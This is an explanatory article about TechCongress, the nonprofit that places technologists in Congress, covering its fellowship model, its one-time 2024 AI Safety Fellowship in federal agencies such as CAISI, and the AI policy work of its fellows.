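# TechCongress: its AI Safety Fellowship and its AI experts in Congress

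## How TechCongress places technologists in Congress

TechCongress is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that pays engineers, data scientists and other technologists to work in the United States Congress for about a year. Those who advise Congress on AI come through its main program, the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, which began in 2016 and covers all technology policy. Each fellow works in the office of a single member or on the staff of a committee. In 2024 TechCongress also announced an AI Safety Fellowship, later renamed the AI Security Fellowship, but this was a one-time, 12-month program to place AI experts in federal agencies rather than in Congress.

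### Why Congress has so few technologists

In 2013 the House of Representatives was about to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill to let companies and the government share information about cyber threats. Travis Moore, then an aide to Representative Henry Waxman of California, had to recommend how to vote. He needed to know what counts as personally identifiable information and what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymize data. He looked for someone on the congressional staff who could explain this, found nobody, and asked a technology company's lobbyist instead.

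Moore (2021), in *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, told that story to explain why he founded TechCongress. He estimated that fewer than twenty of the nearly 3,500 legislative staff in Congress had a background and training in technology. The estimate is Moore's own, and he was asking the committee to support fellowships at the time. Still, a low figure is plausible, because 3,500 staff divided among 535 members comes to six or seven each at most, and they have to cover everything from farm subsidies to foreign wars.

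Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, that no House member appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI, though Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire one. Moran said that in other offices, a staffer handles AI when it comes up, but "it's one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle."

Members can also rely on committee staff, who usually know a subject in more depth than the aides in a personal office. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 but only 1,170 in 2023, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the drop came in 1995, when the count fell to 1,258 from 1,947 the year before. Newt Gingrich's Republicans had won the House in 1994 after promising to cut committee staff by a third. Lenhart, who was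 a TechCongress fellow in 2020, points to the House antitrust investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google as an example of what committee staff can do. It took 16 months and involved more than 240 interviews and almost 1.3 million documents, which is more than a personal office aide with five other subjects could manage.

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office wrote about 750 reports before a push for smaller government led to its closure in the 1990s. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has taken on part of the work and grown from 49 people to more than 100. But according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, much of the remaining gap is filled by whoever offers to help, and these tend to be companies giving briefings. Anthropic and OpenAI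 together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent $26 million. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff on AI, told Transformer that aides come to him with little more than "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI."

Moore argues that technologists are willing to work in Congress but lack a suitable way in. His programs drew 865 applicants in the year before he testified, some willing to take six-figure pay cuts. People usually enter through a campaign job or a family connection, followed by an unpaid internship and then a salary of around $28,000. Moore got his own first internship because his father had worked in the Senate. These routes suit hardly anyone but people in their early twenties. A fellowship with a stipend lets a mid-career engineer work in Congress without connections or such a low salary, but it doesn't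 change the number of permanent staff jobs.

### From two fellows to an independent organization

Moore modeled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). That program brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. A crowdfunding campaign in June 2015 kept Moore's project going long enough to test it. He then built it up inside the Open Technology Institute, the technology policy arm of New America, a Washington think tank.

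New America's *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016) lists the first class's two members: JC Cannon, who had spent 16 years at Microsoft, and John Costello, a Navy veteran who researched Chinese cyber and defense policy. More than 200 people had applied in three weeks. At the time, the fellowship lasted nine months.

Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote a Technology and National Security Fellowship into the defense authorization act for 2020, and Moore says they modeled it on TechCongress. The fellowship places people with science and engineering degrees in the Defense Department or in congressional offices that deal with defense. As far as practicable, it treats them as federal employees on a federal pay scale. TechCongress stayed at New America until 2021, when it became an independent organization.

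### Getting in

TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* sets out two tracks based on experience. Early-career fellows have two to six years, counting graduate school, and mid-career or "senior" fellows have at least eight. People with seven can apply for both and let TechCongress decide. Applicants must be US citizens or recipients of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, the program for people who came to the country as children without legal status. They must also move to Washington, since remote work is not an option. A computer science degree helps but is not required. Fellows don't need a security clearance, though committees that require clearances may be reluctant to take a fellow.

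The application consists of one essay on qualifications and one on motivation, a memo on a technology policy question, a résumé, and the names of two references. Applicants remove their names from the résumé because the first review is blind. TechCongress allows applicants to use AI to write their applications, but reminds them that every other applicant has access to the same language models.

According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a panel scores each anonymous application on motivation, qualifications and "technical translation," the ability to explain technology to people who don't work in it. Applicants who score well get a 20-minute interview, and some get a second, 45-minute interview. Reference checks and offers follow. TechCongress estimates that the whole process takes eight to ten weeks. That looks optimistic, because applications for the January 2027 class closed on June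 25, 2026, and TechCongress aimed to settle the class in the middle of November, about 20 weeks later.

TechCongress also says that it passes over candidates with narrow interests or policy agendas. This must take judgment, since most experts in the field hold views of some kind. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* lists the 14 people selected, including a privacy engineer from Instagram, a roboticist with a doctorate, a lawyer with two computer science degrees and a data scientist who had studied public opinion for political campaigns.

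### Finding an office

Fellows arrive in January and spend three weeks in orientation before any office takes them on. According to TechCongress (2026), the first week of that year's orientation covered the structure of Congress, the jurisdictions of its committees and the path of a bill. In the second week, fellows practiced the writing they would do in Congress, mostly memos and letters, and learned how to plan a hearing. Former fellows walked them through real cases, including a bill on algorithmic accountability and another on data privacy. The class also visited the Congressional Research Service, which answers research questions for members and staff. Orientation ended on January 29 with a reception on Capitol Hill, where fellows met staff from offices that might host them.

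Fellows and offices then choose each other. TechCongress emails the names and biographies of the class to House and Senate offices, and any office with room can interview whomever it likes, as TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains. Fellows also approach offices themselves. An office makes its offer directly to the fellow, without clearing it with TechCongress or the ethics committees. Each office can take only one fellow, so it makes one offer at a time, which the fellow can decline. TechCongress allows two and a half to three weeks for this process, but in 2026 it stretched across February and March.

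Placement works like a small job market, and fellows do not always get the placement they wanted. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, told Roll Call that she had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

TechCongress aims to send equal numbers of fellows to Democrats and Republicans, which limits where they can be placed. When recruiting for 2026, it planned for ten places with each party. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists eight placements in Democratic offices, six in Republican offices and one with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party label. Ten of the 15 fellows went to personal offices and five to committees. Nine had AI among their subjects.

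TechCongress says that no fellow has failed to find a placement. However, 16 people started orientation in January 2026, and the placement list that spring had 15 names. Either someone left for another reason or the claim needs qualifying.

### The year's work, and who pays for it

The host office directs the fellow's work, and TechCongress pays the stipend. Congressional ethics rules forbid the office to add to it, so the fellow never goes on Congress's payroll. For 2027 the stipend is $100,600 for mid-career fellows, who serve from January through December, and $6,500 a month for early-career fellows, who serve from January through October. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* advertises the early-career stipend as $78,000 a year, but the total for ten months is $65,000. Fellows also get up to $425 a month toward health insurance, up to $2,000 for moving, and $500 for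 office clothes.

In most other respects, fellows are treated like staff. They get a congressional badge and email address, report to a senior aide such as the legislative director, and must follow House or Senate ethics rules. TechCongress requires them to sign a statement that they have no conflicts of interest, including through the finances of a partner or dependents. Senate offices must register a fellow with the Ethics Committee within 30 days and file again every quarter. Supervisors do not have to report to TechCongress.

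Fellows advise on policy and do not provide IT support. They research questions for the member, draft bills and oversight letters, prepare hearings and meet groups that want something from the office. The host office can also assign them subjects outside technology, and small offices do. In 2026, the fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee covered space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during the fellowship, and that it judges their success more by what they have learned.

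An office that has just had a TechCongress fellow usually cannot have another the next year. Under ethics rules, a fellow should not do the job of a full-time employee, and TechCongress interprets these rules as ruling out back-to-back placements. An office that has come to depend on its fellow therefore has to hire a technologist or go without one for a while.

By the end of 2025, 35 fellows had moved into permanent congressional jobs. TechCongress starts preparing fellows for the job search halfway through the term and pays for sessions with a career coach. It says about a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. On its *About Us* page, TechCongress says more than two-thirds stay in "the public sector," which is consistent with the other breakdown only if think tanks and nonprofits count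 as public.

### The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship

TechCongress modeled the AI Safety Fellowship on its one earlier temporary program for an urgent need. The idea for that earlier program came from the House. In March 2019 Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, announced that he and his Republican counterpart, Kevin McCarthy, were committed to a digital service for Congress. They wanted something like the US Digital Service, the team of technologists that President Obama set up for the executive branch in 2014.

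After the pandemic sent Congress home, TechCongress interviewed technologists from other countries' legislatures, then designed and launched a pilot, the Congressional Digital Service Fellowship, all in under six weeks. Nextgov's *Amid Pandemic, Congressional Digital Service Fellowship Launches to Improve Legislative Branch IT* (2020) reported that applications opened at the end of April, with a deadline of May 10. The House's Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress hosted the director, Leisel Bogan, and three fellows for ten months. These fellows worked on Congress's own technology. TechCongress' *The Congressional Digital Service Fellowship Report* lists projects on electronic filing of bills, the systems offices use to track constituents, rules for cloud computing, and cybersecurity.

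In early 2022 the House announced a permanent digital service and planned to bring in TechCongress fellows alongside new employees. TechCongress says it played a "catalytic part" in this. The leaders of both parties had wanted such a service before the pilot existed, so the fellowship cannot take credit for the idea. But the fellowship gave the House a working example, in view of the committee responsible for recommending such changes.

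### Growth and new fields

The main program has grown steadily, though the published totals are not quite consistent. TechCongress had placed 29 people by April 2020. The total was over 119 by July 2024, according to the Computing Research Association's *Congressional Innovation Fellowships Accepting Applications for 2025 Class*. TechCongress (2025) reported 123 in June of that year and more than 130 in December, and Roll Call reported 140 in February 2026. Fellows start in January, so no new class explains the rise between June and December 2025, and the 14 fellows of 2025 should already have brought the total past 130 by June. TechCongress probably updates its figures irregularly or includes its smaller programs in only some totals. A reasonable estimate is about 140 by early 2026.

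TechCongress has also broadened what it means by "technologist." For the 2026 class, it invited applications from people in digital service delivery, climate technology, criminal justice and space science, reasoning that technology is now part of policy in all of those areas. It sought one or two such fellows in a class of up to 20, and selected its second climate technology fellow and its first in government innovation. For 2027, it dropped criminal justice and space from the list, which now covers climate and energy, government innovation, and how the government funds and conducts science.

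## The 2024 AI Safety Fellowship in federal agencies

Until 2024, TechCongress ran programs only in Congress. It created the AI Safety Fellowship for the executive branch because of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence," gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, most of them due within a year.

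### What the agencies had to do

The four departments that TechCongress later named as possible hosts had a large share of this work. The Commerce Department had to write guidelines for testing AI systems and collect safety reports from companies training the largest models. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model could help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Homeland Security had to deal with AI risks to power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The State Department was to lead the work with other countries.

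Biden also told the Department of Energy to set up an office to coordinate AI development across its programs and 17 national laboratories. The office opened in December 2023, according to the department's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). It made its public debut in May 2024, according to Edwards's *Energy Department Debuts Office of Critical & Emerging Technology* (2024).

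Few agencies had enough people who could do such work. The order included a section on hiring AI talent, but ordinary civil service pay was capped at $191,900 in 2024, far below what AI companies offered experienced researchers. The government also took more than three months on average to fill a job, and Commerce had only 270 days to publish its main testing guidelines. A fellowship avoids part of this problem because an outside organization finds and pays the fellows.

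### What TechCongress offered

TechCongress set the stipend at $190,000 for the 12 months, almost exactly the civil service pay ceiling. TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists $96,720 a year for senior fellows in Congress in 2026, so the 2024 stipend was nearly double that. Fellows would work from federal offices in Washington or San Francisco, starting in August or September 2024. That start was rather late for people whose main job was to help carry out the order, since Commerce's 270-day deadline was July 26.

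According to TechCongress' *AI Safety Fellowship*, fellows might assess AI threats with experts from across government, advise agency leaders and their chief AI officers, and help write technical guidelines. Their research could cover red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. They might also contribute to capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it can write working malware. Other engineers were already building these evaluations, and the fellows would only be "informing" them. TechCongress also expected fellows to write about their experience and represent the program at events.

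The program was for mid- to late-career people with at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science or a related field, though TechCongress said successful candidates might not meet every requirement. An independent board selected fellows from applications with names and other identifying details removed. It looked for technical skill, commitment to the social side of technology and the potential to lead in AI policy.

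TechCongress planned to settle each agency placement when it made the offer, based on the applicant's skills and experience. In the congressional program, fellows arrive without an office and then look for one. The agency program also had stricter citizenship rules than the congressional one. According to *The AI Safety Fellowship*, a notice on the job board of Women in Security and Privacy (WISP), it was open only to US citizens who could pass an agency background check.

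As in Congress, fellows had to sign a conflict-of-interest statement. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, a later version of the program page, treats an interest as a conflict if it would significantly impair a fellow's objectivity or give anyone an unfair competitive advantage. The rule covers past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, along with board seats and consulting work. Future activities matter a lot in a 12-month job because a fellow who tests a company's models may soon apply to work there. Fellows also had to follow the conduct rules for federal employees.

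### Why TechCongress left Congress, and a common mistake

In its announcement, TechCongress acknowledged that placing fellows in agencies might seem odd ("I know 'congress' is in our name, but…") and explained that its mission is to support technical skills in government generally. The fellowship was meant to be a stopgap while agencies built up their own staff, and a "proof of concept," meaning that agencies would see what AI safety experts could do and then create jobs for them. TechCongress cited its digital service pilot as the model and promised not to run the AI program again.

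The name still misled people about where fellows would work. On June 3, 2024, *dschwarz's Quick takes* (dschwarz, 2024) gave the June 12 application deadline on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people interested in AI safety look for jobs. The post described TechCongress as placing technologists with members of Congress and wrongly said the new fellowship was in the legislative branch. It contrasted the program with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models, which it correctly placed in the executive branch.

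Peter Wildeford replied later that day that TechCongress did make executive branch placements and that this role seemed to be one of them. Wildeford was right about the fellowship, but the mistake is easy to make because every other TechCongress program has been in Congress. The difference matters for measuring the organization's influence on legislation, since these fellows worked for agencies that carry out policy rather than for members of Congress.

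### Who served, and where

TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists six AI Security Fellows below the 14 people who went to Congress that year. Four of the six fellows worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and is the body that dschwarz had contrasted with the fellowship.

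The four had quite different jobs there:

- Ben Edelman, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Harvard, leads work on the security of AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running software. According to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*, his team tracks how vulnerable AI systems are to attack.
- Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey developed techniques to make evaluations of the most advanced AI systems more precise, as TechCongress' *Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey* explains. His earlier research was on measuring the social effects of machine learning.
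- Jason Liang evaluates AI systems for national security risks, working with their developers and other agencies, according to the Institute for Progress' *Jason Liang*. He had been a product manager at Scale AI, where he worked on machine learning for defense agencies.
- Peter Cihon leads CAISI's partnerships with industry and its work on standards. TechCongress' *Peter Cihon* gives his title as senior advisor and says he previously led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, the code-hosting company.

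These jobs closely match the 2024 task list. Edelman's goes beyond it because he runs a team, while the program page offered fellows a chance to contribute to other people's technical work. His subject has also become a larger part of CAISI's work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) responds to CAISI's public request for advice on securing agents. It proposes a way to monitor and interrupt agents while they run, and a standard system for deciding who gets access to advanced AI hacking abilities.

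TechCongress also lists a fifth fellow, Candace Moix, under CAISI, but her entry says she served in the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also places her there, as senior advisor for AI, so the CAISI heading is probably a mistake. Her job was to manage the risks of the government's own AI systems in human services, not to test whether new models can help make weapons. Health and Human Services was not among the four departments that TechCongress had named in 2024. The sixth fellow, Trishala Chaudhary, went to Energy, and nobody on the list went to State or Homeland Security.

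Liang and Moix had already been TechCongress fellows. *Meet the January 2024 Fellows* describes Liang as starting work on AI with Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, and Moix as joining Senator Peter Welch of Vermont. Their government experience must have been useful to an agency. But one of the program's aims was to increase the number of public interest technologists in the federal government, and a third of the people on the list already worked there.

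The fellows seem to have started later than planned. TechCongress dates the group to January 2025, four or five months after the original target, though that date may not apply to everyone. NIST's staff page *Benjamin Edelman* (2024) is dated November 5, 2024, so Edelman was probably at NIST before the new year. TechCongress has not published the exact start and end dates, the number of applicants or the names of the selection board. Its list of six fellows is the best evidence for the size of the group and is consistent with the "several" it had planned.

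### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The fellowship's stated purpose was to help carry out Biden's order, so it lost its formal basis in January 2025, the date TechCongress gives for the group.

The offices where the fellows worked outlasted it. CAISI kept testing models, with more emphasis on national security and on helping industry. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes CAISI as the main point of contact in government for companies that want to test commercial AI systems. According to NIST (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements that give it access to advanced models before release, and it tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. A fellow hired to work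 on evaluations under Biden could have done much the same work under Trump.

The Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies also outlasted the order by at least some months. TechCongress' list uses the name CAISI, so it dates from June 2025 or later, and it still places Chaudhary in that office. She was an aerospace engineer at Boeing before taking an MBA at Yale, where she concentrated on AI and other new technologies. TechCongress' *Trishala Chaudhary* says she works across the department and its laboratories to speed up AI innovation and make the United States more competitive. Her work covers national security, scientific discovery and energy resilience.

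This sounds unlike the program that TechCongress had advertised. In 2024 TechCongress wanted fellows to advance an "equitable future by addressing the present risks and potential harms posed by AI," but Chaudhary's biography mentions neither equity nor harm. The change of president probably doesn't explain the difference, because the office had a similar outlook before the election. In September 2024 the Department of Energy described the office's goal as using the department's expertise to "accelerate progress on critical technologies." A fellow there was always likely to spend much of the year promoting AI. The biography is also a short official summary, and "national security" could easily include work on risks.

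TechCongress has not said when or why it renamed the program the AI Security Fellowship. The new page is largely the old one with "security" in place of "safety," though the paragraph on conflicts of interest still uses the name "AI Safety Fellowship." The aims, tasks and references to Biden's order are otherwise the same, so the new name does not reflect a redesigned program. Both names remain in use. Christina You's *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress* used the old one in 2025, after the order was rescinded.

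### Did the proof of concept work?

TechCongress said the program would demonstrate the need for agencies to hire AI experts, but no agency has announced permanent posts as a result, and TechCongress has not named any. The statement that its one-time programs had "met the challenges of emerging technology" is much weaker than the claim TechCongress makes about the House's digital service.

Edelman's case is the most promising. NIST updated his staff page in December 2025, 13 months after creating it, and still listed him as head of agent security. The page also marks him "(Fed)," which NIST usually uses for federal employees rather than outside associates, so he may have stayed on as a regular employee after the fellowship. But he could have had that status from the start, and the page doesn't give the terms of his appointment.

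Kwegyir-Aggrey's biography describes his work at CAISI in the past tense. Moix has left the Administration for Children and Families and now runs MyCapitol, a nonprofit that maps the influence networks behind legislation, according to the McCain Institute's *Candace Moix*. It is not public whether her old agency hired another AI adviser.

Even if every fellow got a permanent job, it would be hard to credit the program. Unlike the House's digital service, the AI Safety Institute and the Energy office both existed before any fellows arrived, so the government had already decided that it needed AI experts. The fellowship could help these offices find experts sooner, which is useful, but it had less need to show that they were worth hiring. Health and Human Services might have been a better test if Moix's post had continued after she left.

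TechCongress promised not to repeat the program and so far has not. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists no new group in the agencies.

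## What TechCongress fellows have done on AI in Congress

A fellow can't introduce a bill or vote on one. The member decides what to sponsor and what to concede, so a fellow influences legislation by doing the research, drafting and negotiating behind those decisions.

Fellows work on letters, hearings and meetings more often than on bills. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) asked ten current and former fellows which tools they had used. Seven had worked on letters from their member to an agency or company, six on hearings, five on meetings in the office, two on bills and one on amendments. Letters are fairly easy to learn to write, and a bill can easily take longer than the fellowship.

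Shorr also found that fellows were especially useful when lobbyists visited, because the fellows could check their technical claims on the spot. But technical knowledge may matter less than this suggests. One fellow with prior policy experience credited being "an activist more than a technologist," someone who could break a policy problem into pieces small enough to act on.

Crystal Grant, a geneticist who joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020, chose investigations over legislation because Warren's party was in the minority. In TechCongress' *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Grant describes working on three bills that were never introduced. Grant had more success raising racial bias in the algorithms that doctors use, and says this prompted the federal government to investigate such bias for the first time.

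### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

The best documented example of AI legislation that a fellow worked on is the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on November 15, 2023. It appeared to be one of the first bills with specific text for regulating AI testing and use across industries, according to Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan group of senators introduce new AI transparency legislation* (2023).

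The bill regulated AI according to its use. Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023) described a July draft that defined "high-impact" systems as those built to affect people's housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance in ways that put their rights or safety at significant risk. A higher tier, "critical-impact," was for the riskiest uses, and Klobuchar gave critical infrastructure as an example.

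Sen. John Thune's office (2023), in *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, explained what companies would have to do. Those using high-impact systems would send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. Those using critical-impact systems would write detailed risk assessments and also go through certification:

1. Commerce would send Congress and an advisory committee of industry representatives a five-year plan for testing and certifying these systems.
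2. It could then set testing standards, after taking public comments.
3. Companies would certify for themselves that they met the standards, or apply for an exemption.
4. A company that found it had fallen short would have to tell Commerce immediately and propose a fix. Commerce could order it to do more.

The bill would have relied on companies to assess their own systems and report their own failures. It would also have required large internet platforms to tell users when generative AI had created the content they were seeing. The provision closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers directed NIST to support standard methods for detecting "emergent properties," meaning behavior that a system's developers did not anticipate.

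The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill on July 31, 2024, and Senators Tammy Baldwin and Cynthia Lummis joined as sponsors. The committee formally sent the bill to the full Senate on December 18, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*. That Congress ended about two weeks later, and the bill died without a floor vote, though it got further than most bills, which never leave committee.

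TechCongress lists "supporting" the bill among its fellows' achievements, but doesn't name the fellow. It was probably Kelsey Ritchie Frierson. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) places her in Thune's office, working on AI. TechCongress' *Kelsey Ritchie Frierson* says she came from Logically AI, a startup that uses machine learning to find foreign influence campaigns online, and also managed a project on online speech at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Her degrees are in politics, journalism and public policy. Another fellow in her class, the former Qualcomm engineer Anita Rao, worked on AI for Senator John Hickenlooper, one of the bill's original sponsors.

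The dates suggest that Frierson did not come up with the bill's main idea, self-certification. Axios reported on July 18 that the draft already relied on it, and a fellow who began orientation in June could hardly have been in the office for more than a few weeks by then. A Senate source quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Thune determined to push light touch AI bill soon* said Thune had been working on the bill "for several months."

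However, the bill changed between July and November. In the July draft, companies with high-impact systems also had to certify themselves, using a different assessment from the one for the top tier. By November they only had to send in reports. Thune was looking for Democratic partners during those months, and FedScoop's *Top Republican working on ‘light touch’ AI bill* quotes a Senate source as saying that he was "determined" to make the bill bipartisan. A fellow working on AI in the office would probably have taken part in those talks, but no public evidence shows which changes, if any, were hers. Thune's office did not mention a fellow when it announced the bill, which proves little because members rarely credit their staff in public. "Supporting" seems a fair word for what TechCongress can show, but the evidence doesn't justify a stronger one.

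### AI work in the class of 2025

Eight of the 14 fellows of 2025 had AI among their assigned subjects, according to TechCongress. Five of them worked for Republicans.

| Fellow | Host office | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Burtell | Sen. Cynthia Lummis (R) | AI and competition policy |
| Connor Sandagata | Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | AI and science policy |
| Akash Wasil | House select committee on China (R staff) | AI, semiconductors, export controls |
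| Joe Putnik | House Judiciary Committee (R staff) | AI and free speech, government oversight, antitrust |
| Pauls Toma | House Appropriations Committee (R staff) | AI, blockchain |
| Lauren Luo | Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D) | AI, data privacy, antitrust, consumer protection |
| Anna Nickelson | Sen. Ben Ray Luján (D) | AI, social media, broadband |
| Dhruv Kathuria | Rep. Jan Schakowsky (D) | AI in health care, privacy, autonomous vehicles |

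Rahul Hebbar could be a ninth. He handled export controls for the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and these controls include the rules on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Three of the eight fellows worked for sponsors of the Thune–Klobuchar bill (Klobuchar, Luján and Lummis), but the bill had died before they arrived. TechCongress credits the class with supporting legislation on the "responsible deployment" of generative AI, on age verification and on cybersecurity, but doesn't name a bill.

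Wasil's placement is the easiest to connect to specific work. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a June 25 hearing about why the United States must lead in AI. The committee's chairman and its top Democrat used the hearing to introduce the No Adversarial AI Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies, such as DeepSeek, that are tied to China and other adversaries, unless the agencies first got an exception. Both the hearing and the bill fell within Wasil's subjects, and he had probably been at the committee for several months, so he may well have helped prepare them. But the committee has a team of technology staff, and no public information distinguishes his work from theirs.

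In January 2026, after Hebbar had become a permanent staff member, his committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. One witness warned of "myths" that were leading US policymakers toward a losing strategy, according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Hebbar handled export controls, but his part in the hearing is unknown. Burtell went to the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank. AFPI's *Matthew Burtell* calls him a former "AI Fellow" in Lummis's office and doesn't connect him to any bill.

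### The class of 2026

TechCongress lists 16 fellows for 2026, including one, Chris Pisani, without a host office. Pisani is a computer science doctoral candidate who advised senior leaders at the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He must be the person missing from the spring list of 15 placements. Either he never found an office or TechCongress hasn't updated his entry.

Nine of the 16 biographies mention AI. Alexander Koch, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is interested in AI governance and export controls. Liz Merrigan, who led teen content safety for the Facebook app at Meta, works for Senator Brian Schatz and wants child safety and transparency rules to keep up with AI. Indri Adisoemarta, with Representative Doris Matsui, knows about model transparency and AI infrastructure's energy needs. Yalini Prabhakaran led responsible AI work at GitHub before joining the Democratic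 staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Katherine Jin worked on AI bills for a New York state senator before joining Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

None of the 16 biographies mentions catastrophic risk, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control. Each biography is only three or four sentences long and may omit some of a fellow's work, and "AI governance" could include such risks. Still, the fellows look like technology policy generalists. TechCongress says it wants generalists and passes over candidates with narrow interests.

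A fellow's background can also differ a lot from the host office's work on AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked with Republican Jay Obernolte on one of the most ambitious federal AI proposals so far. It would require large developers to be audited twice a year by licensed outside organizations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Trahan's fellow, the software developer Matthew McMillan, lists privacy, scams and competition as his interests. He may have worked on the proposal anyway, since small offices share out work as it comes in. But it would be a mistake to credit TechCongress with every AI bill from a host office.

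### From fellowships to staff jobs

Travis Moore told Roll Call that technical expertise "needs to live in-house." According to Shorr, TechCongress sees an office keeping its fellow on as permanent staff as the clearest success. The theory is that once an office has seen what a technologist can do, it will create a job for one.

By this measure 2025 was a good year. Five of the 14 fellows moved into staff jobs, against about a quarter of earlier fellows, bringing the total to 35. Four of the five stayed with their host offices. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* lists their new subjects, and two of the jobs explicitly include AI:

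- Sandagata moved from Rounds to Lummis as a policy advisor on AI, technology, export controls and permits for data centers.
- Ilona Bodnar became a technical policy advisor to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, covering AI, quantum computing, government technology purchasing and cybersecurity.

Hebbar works on global technology standards and export controls on emerging technology. Kathuria covers emerging technologies, labor, trade and telecommunications. Joshua Chavez works on defense technology for Representative John McGuire of Virginia.

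Lummis's office is close to what the theory predicts. It had a fellow working on AI in 2025 and then hired a former fellow to do similar work. Five other offices hosted fellows in both 2025 and 2026: Rounds, House Foreign Affairs, the China committee, House Appropriations and the Democratic staff of House Judiciary. TechCongress says it generally doesn't allow such back-to-back placements. Of the five, only Foreign Affairs appears to have hired its 2025 fellow. The others may have wanted to and failed, or the fellows may have had better offers. But an office has less reason to pay for a technologist if it can get a second one for free.

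The total of 35 also overstates how many former fellows work in Congress today, because it seems to count everyone who ever moved into a staff job. Some of these jobs depend on elections. Irwin notes that the party in power hires most committee staff, so if Democrats won the House, they could choose most of its AI experts.

Representative Nathaniel Moran plans to add an aide to his personal staff just for AI. He has already introduced a bill requiring leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and cosponsored another requiring them to keep the ability to shut down their models. None of his committees handles major AI legislation, so he can't rely on committee staff for this work. If Irwin is right that Moran is the first to add such an aide, these jobs barely exist in the House ten years after the first TechCongress fellows arrived.

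There is little reason to credit TechCongress for Moran's decision. Neither TechCongress' *Our impact* nor the lists for 2025 and 2026 include him among the House members who have hosted its fellows. He sits on the China committee, which had a fellow in both years, so he may have seen one at work. The new position is also called a fellowship, and it may not become a permanent job.

### How much credit fellows can take

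Most claims about what fellows achieved come from TechCongress or from the fellows themselves. Shorr's evaluation is more detailed, but Shorr spoke only to fellows and their supervisors, and writes that the project did not focus on "judging performance or probing for weakness." The evaluation also dates from 2018, before Congress paid much attention to generative AI.

Nobody seems to have compared offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't. A simple comparison would be misleading, because offices that want a technologist are probably already more interested in technology. Seven of the ten placements in Shorr's sample happened because of the member's committee assignments. It would be better to compare offices that had a fellow with offices that tried to get one and failed, though some of those would have had help from elsewhere. In September 2023 the American Association for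 the Advancement of Science had AI fellows with five senators and the Senate Banking Committee, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023).

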